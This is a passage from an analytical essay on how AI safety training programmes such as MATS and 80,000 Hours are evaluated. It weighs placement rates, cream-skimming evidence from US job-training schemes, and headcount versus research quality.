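The interviews also suggest that employers will be short of different skills in future. Most demand in technical research was for people who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. Employers also expected that over two to five years they would need fewer junior staff who mainly carry out technical tasks. A programme that trains people for the jobs employers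 can't fill today may therefore add to a surplus by the time its alumni look for work.

Some safety jobs at the leading AI companies involve building research ideas into the models that customers use. The companies fill many of these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems. A fellow who gets such a job may well have beaten an internal candidate who could have started sooner.

MATS Research describes all this as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. It had not formally checked how well a similar 2024 report had held up, though the newer report's author thought the 2024 categories still applied.

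### Finding candidates for employers

80,000 Hours runs a service that suggests candidates to hiring managers, which provides some evidence from the employers' side. Between restarting the service in 2023 and publishing its 2025 review, it carried out 491 searches and knew of 24 placements, or about one for every 20 searches.

This rate will probably rise, since more than half of the searches took place in 2025 and some of the employers may still be hiring. But each search produces many leads. The service sent employers 5,376 leads in 2023 and 2024 alone, so fewer than one lead in 200 has resulted in a known placement of this kind.

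Searches with a low success rate can still be worthwhile if each takes little staff time. They used to take two to five hours each, and automation has cut some to as little as five minutes. Even if all 491 had taken five hours, the total would be about 100 hours per known placement, not counting the work of running and developing the service.

For 15 of the placements, all in 2025, 80,000 Hours thinks the search mattered because the employer hired someone who hadn't applied by another route and whom it wasn't otherwise considering. This is stronger evidence than alumni's answers about whether a programme helped them, because an employer can confirm these facts about its hiring process.

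80,000 Hours goes further and says the 15 took roles that otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled. Its evidence shows only that the employers probably wouldn't have found those candidates. The employers may have had others on their shortlists who would have done the jobs equally well. To know whether the roles would have stayed empty, one would have to ask the employers what they planned to do if their searches failed.

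80,000 Hours also says that the main limit on the service is now the number of impactful roles, since it can comfortably produce 10 to 20 lists of candidates a week. This points to a shortage of openings more than of people, but the evidence is weak because listing promising candidates is much easier than finding someone an employer will hire.

### Programmes as a screening service

Even if someone equally good would eventually have taken each job, a fellowship can save employers much of the work of finding and assessing candidates. A commenter on the audit made this point and added that what looks like a selection effect may partly be a benefit the programme created. The auditor agreed that screening was a real service to employers.

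The MATS interviews support this reply. Employers said they most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. A fellowship lets an established researcher observe someone for months, which an employer short of senior staff can't easily do itself. Employers also wanted mentors to assess fellows in a standard way on qualities such as independence and research judgement, because ordinary academic references praise everyone.

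Screening candidates is worth much less than adding a new researcher, though. Suppose each of the 80 placements in the invented fellowship saves an employer 40 hours of senior staff time. The total is 3,200 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work. That's a useful saving when senior people are scarce, but a reader who sees "80 people placed" will imagine something much larger.

If screening is a fellowship's main benefit, there may also be more efficient ways to provide it. Some employers suggested four-week work trials only for hiring. They thought these would let them assess four or five times as many candidates, but the trials wouldn't produce the research that fellows normally do. However, employers also said that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision, and a four-week trial would presumably be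 worse at this.

Screening can cause displacement. Once employers rely on fellowships to identify good candidates, they are less likely to notice an equally good person who hasn't done one. The reviewer of hiring needs thought it was already hard to become an attractive candidate without a research fellowship, and that people with general skills often had to rely on personal connections. A fellowship's high placement rate could partly reflect an advantage over applicants who would have done the job equally well. This happened with the job seekers in France.

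### What hiring records could settle

The auditor knew of no public test of whether AI safety lacks good people or lacks jobs for them. She suggested several kinds of hiring data that could help.

| Data | How to read it |
|---|---|
| How long each job stays open | Long vacancies suggest a shortage, but so would a slow hiring process |
| How often employers advertise the same job again | Repeated adverts suggest that nobody suitable applied |
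| Applicants per hire, for each type of role | A low number suggests a shortage; a high one means little unless employers also record how many applicants they would have hired |
| Hiring managers' reasons for failed searches | These could separate a lack of candidates from a lack of money or supervisors |

The most direct method would be to ask hiring managers, each time they fill a job, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. Their answers would give an estimate of *f* for each type of role. If managers usually had an equally good second choice for junior research jobs but not for heads of operations, a funder could discount the junior research placements more heavily.

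Managers may exaggerate how much better their chosen candidate was, particularly once the two have started working together. Rating all the finalists before making an offer could reduce this. An evaluator could also check on the runners-up a year later to find out how many had found other safety jobs, how many had left the field, and whether the job they missed was the only one open to them.

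## Do placement rates favour people who are easy to place?

A programme can raise its placement rate by admitting people who will find jobs easily. Economists use the term "cream-skimming" for admitting the people most likely to have a good recorded outcome, whether or not they gain most from the programme.

### Two invented applicants

Two hypothetical applicants, Anna and Ben, are competing for the last place on a fellowship. Anna has published research, and has an 80% chance of getting an AI safety job without the fellowship and a 90% chance with it. Ben is a software engineer who knows nobody in the field, and the fellowship would raise his chance from 10% to 50%. Admitting Anna would do more for the placement rate, because she is more likely to end up in a safety job, but admitting Ben would do more to enlarge the field, because the fellowship raises his chance by 40 percentage points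 and hers by 10. On average, ten people like Anna would produce nine placements, one of them caused by the fellowship, while ten people like Ben would produce five, four of them caused by the fellowship.

Cream-skimming reduces a programme's effect only when the people who are easiest to place gain less than the others, and the placement rate can't show whether they do. If the fellowship raised everyone's chances by the same amount, the field would grow equally whoever got in. If Anna had only a 40% chance without the fellowship, she would gain 50 percentage points and be the better choice by either standard.

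### Job training in the United States

The best evidence on cream-skimming comes from a training scheme for poor Americans created by the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982. It became the largest federal programme of its kind, and its more than 600 local centres offered classroom courses, subsidised work at private firms and help looking for a job.

*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) describes how the government judged these centres. Each year the government set targets for the share of trainees who had jobs when they left the programme or 13 weeks later, and for the average wages of those in work. States compared each centre's results with its targets and gave extra money to those that did well, sometimes as much as 20% to 30% of their regular budget. Centres could spend this money more freely than their regular budget, but couldn't pay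 it to staff as bonuses.

Like a placement rate, the targets did not account for what trainees would have earned without the programme. But the government gave states a formula for adjusting the targets for local economic conditions and the kinds of people a centre trained, so a centre that trained people who were harder to place could have a lower target. The placement rates that MATS, LASR Labs and other AI safety programmes publish have no such adjustment.

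### Early results and real gains

Economists could check these measures because 16 of the centres took part in an experiment. Researchers randomly chose which accepted applicants got access to the programme and which were refused it for 18 months, then compared the two groups' employment and earnings.

In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) sorted the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as education, recent work and training centre. They estimated how much the programme had raised each group's earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months. Then they tested whether the groups that did best on four short-term measures had also gained the most.

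If the measures had worked well, these relationships would all have been positive. Of the 32 that they estimated, 20 were negative.

| Short-term measure | Negative relationships, women | Negative relationships, men |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage on leaving | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Weekly earnings 13 weeks later | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Employment on leaving | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Employment 13 weeks later | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

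Most of the relationships were too weak to distinguish from zero. In the strongest, groups of women who left with higher wages had gained less employment, but this explained only about 12% of the variation in gains between groups. The employment measures, which are closest to a placement rate, predicted gains better for men. Heckman and colleagues concluded that the short-term results had essentially no correlation with long-term effects. Because the estimates are noisy, they are better evidence that the measures were uninformative than that they were negatively related to gains.

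One likely reason is that good training can lead to more training. Someone who goes from a JTPA course to college may have no job 13 weeks later but earn more for decades. Similarly, a programme that checks for jobs after four or six months would record an AI safety fellow who starts a PhD as unplaced, unless it counts further study.

Four of six other studies that Heckman and colleagues reviewed reached similar conclusions. In one of them, Burghardt and Schochet (2001) compared centres in Job Corps, another federal training programme. Centres that had ranked in the top third nationally for three years running hadn't helped their trainees systematically more than those in the bottom third. This is a reason to be wary of ranking fellowships by placement rate.

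In the most favourable of the six studies, of a scheme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides, trainees' short-term results did correlate with their gains in earnings. The trainees were fairly similar people learning the same skills for one occupation that needed workers. An AI safety bootcamp with a fixed curriculum may resemble this scheme more than a fellowship whose participants each do a different project, so placement rates may be more informative for bootcamps.

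These comparisons can't show whether the targets made staff work harder. If extra effort had raised every trainee's earnings by $100, the differences between groups would have stayed the same. The only evidence Heckman and colleagues knew of on this came from Britain, where incentives improved the productivity of small teams but not large ones.

### Whom did the centres choose?

In Tennessee, Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993) estimated that JTPA's placement rate would have fallen from 70.7% to 61.6% if eligible people had taken part at random. Staff may not have caused the whole difference, because eligible people also decide whether to apply. Heckman and colleagues point to a 1995 study by Heckman and Smith, which found that many of the least educated didn't know the programme existed. The study also found that even among applicants whom the centres had accepted, those without a high-school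 education or recent work were less likely to enrol, and staff had the most influence at this stage.

*What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1996) found the opposite of cream-skimming at a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas. Using data on everyone who applied over two years, it found that caseworkers preferred the least employable applicants, although this made the centre's targets harder to reach. Heckman and colleagues attribute this to a wish to help the neediest. They found only weak evidence that the caseworkers chose the people who would gain most, and suggest that the targets may have been a useful counterweight to the caseworkers' preferences.

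Corpus Christi shows that paying for placements doesn't always lead to cream-skimming, but it was one of more than 600 centres, so it can't show how often it does. *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004), a wider review, found that, according to most of the evidence, performance systems had led to cream-skimming and strategic behaviour without increasing the average benefit of taking part.

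Where cream-skimming did happen, it probably did little to reduce the gains from training. Heckman and colleagues ranked women in the experiment by their earnings, assuming that training hadn't changed their order. They found no gain for the bottom fifth, who had no earnings with or without the programme, and a fairly constant gain of about $800 over 18 months for those between the 20th and 90th percentiles. Choosing a woman from the 80th percentile over one from the 40th would therefore have made almost no difference to the total gain. Other comparisons gave mixed results. Women on welfare seemed to gain more than other women, which would make cream-skimming wasteful, but men who already had jobs seemed to gain more than men who didn't.

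Heckman and colleagues concluded that objections to cream-skimming in JTPA have to be based mainly on fairness. AI safety could be different, because the value of people's work may vary far more than JTPA trainees' earnings gains did.

### Changing the record

A centre could also improve its figures without changing whom it admitted. JTPA measured whether trainees had jobs on leaving, so a centre that could choose the leaving date had a reason to keep unemployed trainees enrolled until they found work. This delay might be harmless bookkeeping, or it might take staff time away from trainees. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) studied how staff in a large government organisation reported their results strategically to get bigger awards, and found that this damaged the organisation's real goal.

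Targets can also change what a programme teaches. In an invented example from Heckman and colleagues, classroom training is worth 100 to a group of trainees and job-search help is worth 40. But job-search help scores 40 on the short-term measure and classroom training scores 20, so a centre that wants an award will switch the group to job-search help. A fellowship could similarly replace research time with interview practice.

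Courty and Marschke's *A General Test of Gaming* proposes a way to detect such responses. An evaluator estimates how strongly a measure correlates with the organisation's true goal before and after people are rewarded for it. If the correlation falls, people are probably gaming the measure. The paper's data from a public organisation fitted this pattern, which is Goodhart's law in its strict sense. Nobody can yet run this test on AI safety fellowships, because it needs reliable estimates of their effects from before and after the recent growth in funding.

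### Why fellowships want the strongest applicants

AI safety programmes say that they choose the strongest people they can get. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Ryan Kidd of MATS gave these figures in the comments on his late 2025 post, *AI safety undervalues founders*.

Kidd explained MATS's policy in his reply to the audit. He regards mentors, not fellows, as its main clients. They volunteer their time, they have the final say over which fellows they take, and the best of them want to work only with the best applicants. Strong mentors also seem to be much rarer than strong fellows. If MATS sent a mentor a weaker applicant, it would waste some of the mentor's time and might lose the mentor.

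This arrangement makes gaming less likely, since a volunteer mentor has little reason to care about MATS's placement rate. In the JTPA centre for Cook County, which includes Chicago, managers passed the pressure on to their contractors. They set contractors much higher targets than the centre faced, and gave the most weight to past cost per placement when awarding new contracts. At MATS, the pressure would have to work less directly, for example through which mentors it invites or how its staff help them with selection.

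Heavy-tailed impact is another reason to choose strong applicants. The commenter who had worked with ML4Good wrote that its courses are mostly for the three best participants, who often have more impact than the other twelve combined. If Anna's work would be worth ten times as much as Ben's, a 10-point increase in her chances is worth more than a 40-point increase in his:

0.10 × 10 = 1.0, compared with 0.40 × 1 = 0.4

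Anna is the better choice if her work would be worth more than four times as much as Ben's. A programme that admitted people only to raise its placement rate would then be right to choose her, but it would have done so without considering the value of her work.

The auditor replied that exceptional applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. If the fellowship raised Anna's chance of entering only from 97% to 99%, her work would have to be worth 20 times as much as Ben's. A funder would need to know how valuable the best people are and how much they need the programme, but there are no good estimates of either.

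Programmes also have to recognise the best people in advance. The auditor cited a senior researcher's assessments of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who eventually did best had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The ML4Good commenter was more confident and couldn't recall anyone from the lowest-rated tenth of a course finishing in the top tenth. Both observations can be true, because raters can rule out the weakest candidates without being able to identify the very best.

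A low acceptance rate doesn't prove cream-skimming, because a programme would admit many of the same people whether it wanted to satisfy its mentors, find a few exceptional researchers or publish a high placement rate. Its motives would most affect its decisions about able applicants who are hard to place quickly, such as an excellent student with three years left of a degree, or someone who can't get a visa for the countries where most employers are. Programmes' application records could show whether they began rejecting such people as funders paid more attention to placements.

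### Which jobs look like success?

Counting placements could also influence which jobs people aim for. Almost any definition of a safety role includes a research post at a well-known AI safety organisation, and an evaluator can recognise such a post from a LinkedIn profile. A civil servant or an engineer at a chip company may do equally useful work that is much harder to recognise as safety work.

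80,000 Hours had a related problem within effective altruism. In its 2019 review, it admitted that it hadn't been clear enough about the high-impact jobs outside the movement's organisations. People were focusing too much on jobs in those organisations, given how few there were, and 80,000 Hours thought its miscommunication might be partly responsible. It published a post to correct this, but that wasn't enough, and it then recorded podcast episodes on the subject and enlarged its job board, almost entirely with jobs at other employers.

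Jan Kulveit, a researcher active in the movement, thought 80,000 Hours' points system was partly to blame. In a 2019 online discussion, he quoted the organisation's 2015 description of the scoring. He argued that, taken literally, it implied that large numbers of people should plan to work at Open Philanthropy and see any other job as a failure, and that student organisers would do best by persuading everyone to make such plans. He also objected that people earned points for changing their intentions, even if few of them would ever get the jobs.

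Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that they had no strict formula and that the passage was out of date. They judged the larger changes individually and considered whether people had followed through. Only 25% of the top-rated changes involved jobs at effective altruism organisations. Another participant thought 25% was high for such a small group of employers. A staff member agreed that the best share for the movement as a whole was lower, and said the figure partly reflected where 80,000 Hours had its strongest network.

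The ratings for 2015 and 2016 give Kulveit some support, since half of the top-rated changes were moves to effective altruism organisations. But he was more worried about other people adopting the metric than about how 80,000 Hours used it. Careful scoring by its staff couldn't help with this, because outsiders saw only short descriptions of the ratings. In an example from the post that started the discussion, a member of a local group turns down a job in finance to apply to an effective altruism organisation. The group's organisers could safely call that a success in their impact report, but they might be less sure about someone who had started a PhD in economics.

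This exchange doesn't show that the points system changed anyone's career, because people had other reasons to apply for jobs inside the movement. Those jobs were prestigious and easy to hear about, and applying for one was a quick way to show commitment. The post's author thought that technical AI safety didn't have this problem, because PhDs in machine learning and jobs at companies such as DeepMind already had high status. If so, technical researchers were less likely to favour effective altruism organisations, but they may have favoured established AI companies for similar reasons.

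One of Kidd's critics thinks placement rates at MATS favour people who are easy to place. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, the critic argued that MATS's incentives push it towards machine learning jobs in industry, since the companies offering them have the most money and the jobs attract the most applicants. Kidd had cited better placements, mentor ratings and coding-test scores as signs that fellows' technical ability was improving. The critic suspected that MATS had simply got better at connecting people who have machine learning skills with mentors and employers who want them, which would also increase placements.

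Kidd's own breakdown counts against a strong version of this charge. He reported that 80% of alumni were working on AI safety, and that only 27% of those (22% of all alumni) were at for-profit companies. This doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody knows how many would have gone to companies without MATS. Many of the others work at nonprofits that may also be established research organisations, so a preference for familiar employers might not show up in this breakdown.

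### Founders

Kidd argues that the field's incentives favour researchers over people who start and build organisations. Researchers get higher status, better pay and easier access to good offices and advisers, so talented people have little reason to become founders. He thinks this holds back the whole field, because a good founder can recruit and employ many others. Mentor applications to MATS were growing by 50% a year and fellow applications even faster, but the number of people working in AI safety research was growing by only 25%. At that rate, the field would take about ten years to grow tenfold, whereas Kidd would like it to grow by between 10 and 100 times in eight.

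Headcounts and early follow-up surveys could both make the problem worse. A founder who goes on to employ 20 people initially counts as one placement, the same as a junior researcher who joins an existing team. According to Kidd, MATS's most valuable results, including new organisations, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme ends, so a survey after four or six months would miss most of them.

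But Kidd blames the field's academic origins, the attention that podcasts and career guides give to researchers, and funders who have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations. He doesn't blame placement rates. MATS also publishes the share of its alumni who have founded organisations, so a programme can count people and still give founders credit. Kidd says he has less evidence for his argument than he would like, and acknowledges a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder. The idea that placement counts discourage founders is a plausible guess that his post doesn't demonstrate.

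Kidd's critics doubt that the field needs more founders of every kind. One argued that someone who only wants the field to grow could join a large organisation, which can absorb plenty of people. The same critic expected many inexperienced founders to end up making training environments that AI companies buy to improve their models, which would probably make things worse. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations promoting it. The critic replied that selling training environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that there would be many more of these start-ups within a year or two.

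A separate count of founders would include these start-ups unless someone judged what each organisation did. It could also lead to its own cream-skimming, because programmes could raise the count most easily by admitting people already about to start an organisation.

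## Does counting people reward volume over research quality?

A programme measured by headcount gets the same credit for an average researcher as for one whose work changes the field. If impact is heavy-tailed, the exceptional researcher is worth far more, but may also take far more staff time to find and train. A programme that needs a high headcount to win its next grant therefore has a reason to focus on adding the people who take the least staff time. 80,000 Hours had this problem in 2017, when its points target favoured small career changes over large ones, and it dropped the target.

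Suppose two programmes have the same budget. One admits many people and gives each little attention, while the other admits few and works closely with them. Assume an ordinary graduate produces one unit of research value and an exceptional one produces 100.

| | Large cohort | Small cohort |
|---|---|---|
| People placed in safety jobs | 60 | 20 |
| Ordinary researchers | 59 | 18 |
| Exceptional researchers | 1 | 2 |
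| Total research value | 159 | 218 |

The large cohort has three times as many people, but the small one produces over a third more research value. This result depends on the value of an exceptional researcher, *x*. The large cohort's total is 59 + *x* and the small cohort's is 18 + 2*x*, so the small one produces more only when *x* is above 41. At *x* = 10, the large cohort is ahead on both headcount and research value.

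The example also assumes that the small programme ends up with more exceptional people, which doesn't follow from heavy-tailed impact alone. If the large programme could admit the same 20 people, give them the same attention and then add 40 more, it would do better on both counts. The argument against volume therefore works only if the extra people take something away from the best ones or make the field as a whole work less well.

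### Mentors' and managers' time

Senior researchers' time is the clearest example of a resource that extra people use up. Employers that MATS interviewed in late 2025 said each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more. AI tools may be making this worse, because juniors often accept badly designed code that experienced engineers would catch, and somebody then has to rewrite it.

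Suppose a senior researcher's own work is worth 10 units a year, and supervising each junior takes a tenth of their time. Each junior then costs one unit of senior research. A junior who produces two units adds one to the total, while a junior who produces 0.8 reduces it by 0.2, but a headcount rises by one in both cases. (The second junior may still be a good investment if they later become able to supervise others.)

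80,000 Hours published a survey that included estimates of how valuable organisations' recent hires were. In 2018, it admitted that it had given too little thought to the possibility that hiring and managing new people takes up a lot of senior staff time, which would offset much of their value. It didn't think this changed its core advice, but it warned readers not to rely on the figures.

Volume also makes selection harder. Weronika Żurek's review of hiring needs, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), points out that when a fellowship gets thousands of applications, its staff have very little time for each one and may choose less well. Reading SPAR's latest 6,000 applications at ten minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's work.

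### Crowding into familiar topics

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who was Ryan Kidd's mentor at MATS, thinks that most people in the field work on problems that are easy to make progress on rather than the ones that matter most. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

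Wentworth illustrates this with two invented newcomers, Alice and Bob, who join a programme such as MATS or AI Safety Camp. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realises she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge the answer. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on topics that produce visible results, whether or not those topics are valuable.

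This part of the argument is about visible results and has little to do with headcounts. A count of publications would favour Bob, but a placement count would treat Alice and Bob equally, since a job in technical governance is also a safety job.

Wentworth blames the state of the field on recruitment through university effective altruism groups, which in his view bring in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks making progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, and that training programmes can't replace years of technical study. If he is right, a programme could add hundreds of students to the field without adding anyone who can work on those problems.

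One reviewer of Wentworth's post said that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and that it is often sensible to choose problems on which progress is possible. MATS's figures support the first point, since in 2023 its median fellow was a master's or PhD student and only 10% were undergraduates. Another reviewer found the account of streetlighting insightful but thought that researchers can also do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem. Wentworth mostly assumed that the field was streetlighting and referred readers elsewhere for the evidence, so his post gives readers who think well of mainstream safety research little reason to agree.

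Most of the demand from employers is for people to work on established research agendas, so newcomers could crowd into those agendas even if they were all as able as Wentworth wants. MATS acknowledges in its report on the interviews that training people to set new agendas may be worth more to the field. A fellowship that trained more people to do this might do more good but have a lower placement rate.

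### Weaker shared standards

Some critics of rapid growth worry about how well people in the field reason. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes an incentive for organisers to concentrate on getting people to work on AI safety and worry less about whether their arguments are sound. Many organisers aren't experts in AI safety or machine learning, so they may not notice a weak argument.

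A related worry is that newcomers will adopt their mentors' opinions without examining them. MATS described its precautions against this in a 2023 reply to critics of "mass movement building". Fellows had to submit a plan one month into the in-person programme, explaining which danger their research addressed and how the project would help. MATS also invited speakers who disagreed with each other, and several fellows changed mentors when their interests diverged. These precautions are sensible, but MATS didn't report whether they made fellows more independent.

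Kidd says in *AI safety undervalues founders* that he doesn't really understand the fear of dilution. If outreach attracts many weak candidates, funders and selective programmes can turn them away, and online forums can moderate poor posts more strictly. As a last resort, funders can slow the field's growth.

A critic who replied to Kidd thought turning people away would be much harder than he suggested. The critic argued that people who believe the field owes them money or a position will resent being refused, and that some will learn to imitate whatever selectors look for, which makes applications, references and other signs of ability less reliable for everyone. The critic compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades. Kidd answered that MATS had raised its bar for every round in four years and that he hadn't felt much pressure from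 rejected applicants, although he accepted that it might come later.

### Has the quality of fellows fallen?

The same critic thought the median MATS fellow had obviously got worse over the last few rounds. The critic claimed that half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival by the end of a round. Kidd said this didn't match his experience. He pointed to fellows' rising test scores and mentor ratings, and to their falling acceptance rate. He also pointed to the acceptance rate for mentors, which fell from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% for winter 2026.

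The critic didn't find the acceptance rate reassuring, because it would also fall if more people were trying to game admissions. The critic also asked whether the same mentors were giving higher ratings, or whether MATS had added mentors who mainly wanted machine learning skills. A change in raters can raise the average rating even if the fellows don't change. Kidd didn't provide ratings for individual mentors. He agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about how well fellows carry out research and less about their knowledge of AI safety strategy, and he considered this a good thing.

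Kidd and his critic therefore agree on much of what has changed, but not on whether it is an improvement for fellows to run better experiments but have thought less about the purpose of the research. Headcounts and placement rates can't settle that disagreement.

Nobody has published a study that links headcount targets to lower research quality in AI safety. The evidence in the dispute about MATS consists of one observer's impressions and, on the other side, ratings that outsiders can't examine. Kidd suggested comparing programmes over time, and offered to bet that SPAR's participants have much less research impact on average than MATS's. SPAR had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS. But SPAR is remote and part-time, and Kidd noted that other differences could explain a gap in impact. A lower average in a cheaper programme also wouldn't mean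 that its growth had made anyone's research worse.

Some programmes have acted against the incentive to grow. Many fellowships leave places empty rather than fill them to raise their headcount. 80,000 Hours raised its standard for accepting people for career advice, which reduced calls by about 20%, although annual applications had grown from 5,663 in 2022 to 9,444 in 2024. The criticism that counting people rewards volume seems more plausible for introductory courses and advertising, where adding one more person costs very little.

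### Paid marketing at 80,000 Hours

The clearest recent case in which volume and quality diverged involves newsletter subscribers rather than trainees. Between the start of 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and sponsorship of YouTube creators. Its newsletter list grew from 279,037 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 562,535 at the end of 2024. That is roughly $17 per additional subscriber, but the spending covers six more months than the growth, and many people subscribed for other reasons.

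The organisation reported that its marketing results generally met or exceeded its expectations. But in the second quarter of 2025, it analysed the impact of its adverts and concluded that they weren't attracting particularly promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It decided to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and rely more on its own videos and other content. It kept its book giveaway programme, which the finding didn't affect.

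Consistent with this, the total time people spent with 80,000 Hours' content grew by only 30% while the list doubled, so the newer subscribers may have been less engaged. But that total includes older readers, who may also have lost interest. 80,000 Hours hasn't published the analysis or explained how it identified promising users, so outsiders can't tell how large the shortfall was.

This case supports the critics' view that a growing count can hide a disappointing result for more than two years. It's weaker evidence that counts cause organisations to neglect quality, because 80,000 Hours checked the quality of its audience and then gave up a reliable way to increase its numbers.

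Large numbers don't necessarily mean low quality, as 80,000 Hours found in 2019. That April, it removed the newsletter appeal from its homepage, believing that the appeal mostly attracted people who weren't very engaged. In November it found that these subscribers opened its emails at about the same rate as everyone else, and it put the appeal back.

80,000 Hours now faces the same question about video. The first long film on its new YouTube channel, about the *AI 2027* scenario for AI development, had over three million views in its first month. When the organisation published its 2025 review, it hadn't yet decided which measures to prioritise for the video programme, but it suspected that its podcast's YouTube audience was less engaged than listeners elsewhere.

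### The case for numbers

Heavy-tailed impact can also be a reason to recruit more people. If each entrant has an independent 1% chance of turning out to be exceptional, the chance of getting at least one such person from *n* entrants is

1 − 0.99^*n*

This is 22% for 25 people, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. A programme that could pick out the exceptional people in advance wouldn't need so many attempts, but selectors often can't. For example, two research organisations turned Kidd down before he joined the MATS pilot, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving. He now helps run MATS, which is far larger than it was then. Such stories are easy to find afterwards, though, and we can't learn from them how many of the other people those organisations rejected would have done well.

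Kidd applies the same reasoning to research ideas. If the field lacks good ones, he thinks it should try many approaches and expect a few to succeed. Most clever people don't work on AI safety, so recruiting more widely could bring in new ideas and might raise average research quality. He expects growth to increase the field's total impact even if the average falls.

Growth also lets people specialise. *Building the field of AI safety* estimates that a few dozen people worked full-time on the risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand by 2025. According to Żurek's review, governance organisations now look for experts on AI hardware, information security or the Chinese AI industry. A field of a few dozen people could hardly have a specialist in each of these subjects, let alone staff for recruitment, finance and management. The example with invented cohorts above simply adds up graduates'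 research value, so it would undervalue an "ordinary" graduate who helps several researchers work better.

Bergal, whose team funds MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours, argues that someone who quickly brings an equally talented friend into the field for the rest of the friend's career nearly doubles their own lifetime impact. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* points out a limit to this argument, which is that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research. Bergal thinks the field is far from this limit. She believes many of the people large safety organisations are now hiring could do more good by founding or helping to lead field-building organisations.

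Her main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents were asked to name the four most important influences on their careers, without a list to choose from, and 60% named a programme or organisation that her team was funding. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a survey by the same funder to support its view that the field wouldn't have grown nearly as much without field-building.

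The survey is good evidence that these programmes reached many people who stayed in the field. But Bergal's team found some respondents through field-building organisations, and respondents may have thought of Coefficient Giving's grantees because Coefficient Giving was asking. Bergal acknowledges both problems, and that the answers mainly concern influences from 2020 to 2022. The survey is less useful for choosing between volume and quality, because it includes only people who were already doing promising work. It can't show how many others the same programmes reached without success, or whether smaller, more selective programmes would have found the same people.

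In Bergal's experience, most of the influence of books, blogs and videos comes from a few of them, but courses and events can be quite effective without being exceptionally good. If so, funding many decent programmes would be better than waiting for a few excellent ones. She recognises that field-building can also do harm, for example by misrepresenting ideas to a wide audience or giving influence to people who make the field worse, but thinks the benefits have been much larger.

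She also interviewed Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. He said MATS and Redwood represented two philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done. He was unsure which had worked better, but thought MATS was at least competitive and was glad that a huge amount of the research it had helped produce existed. His opinion carries some weight because he runs the alternative, although Redwood has also hired people through MATS.

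A commenter on Bergal's post doubted that recruiting beginners would remain worthwhile for much longer. The commenter guessed that about half of those who start working seriously on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems' research ability, but accepted that this objection applies much less to policy and communications than to research. In reply to a similar question, Bergal said that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved, including some university students.

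### Safety and capabilities researchers

The argument for growth that depends least on finding exceptional people is that far more people work on making AI powerful than on making it safe. In its 2023 reply, MATS estimated that one additional median fellow working on safety outweighs 5 to 10 additional median capabilities researchers. It argued that safety had more easy discoveries left, and that most capabilities researchers worked on things it considered pointless, such as image generation. It also thought that most of its fellows would have gone into machine learning anyway, so it was adding few people to capabilities research.

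A commenter on Kairos's grant illustrated the point with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. Whether this makes AI safer depends on how the two kinds of work interact. If powerful AI requires a fixed amount of capabilities research, it would arrive about 5% sooner, but the field would do 43% more safety research before then. That looks worthwhile if safety research mainly needs more people, but less so if the research needs time for one result to build on another, or if it also helps companies build more powerful systems.

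Real programmes do much better than one to one. Someone from MATS reported in the same discussion that its alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. This is less favourable than MATS's 2024 survey, in which 56 respondents worked on alignment and one on capabilities, but it's still a large majority. If one safety researcher outweighs *w* capabilities researchers, the harm cancels a share of the benefit equal to

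1 / (8 × *w*)

With *w* = 5, the low end of MATS's estimate, the harm cancels 2.5% of the benefit. But MATS was comparing its fellows with *median* capabilities researchers, and an alumnus who joins a leading company's team for training new models is unlikely to be a median researcher. If they did 20 times as much harm as the median, *w* would fall to 0.25 and the harm would cancel half of the benefit. Anyone who defends large cohorts by arguing that impact is heavy-tailed also has to allow for heavy-tailed harm.

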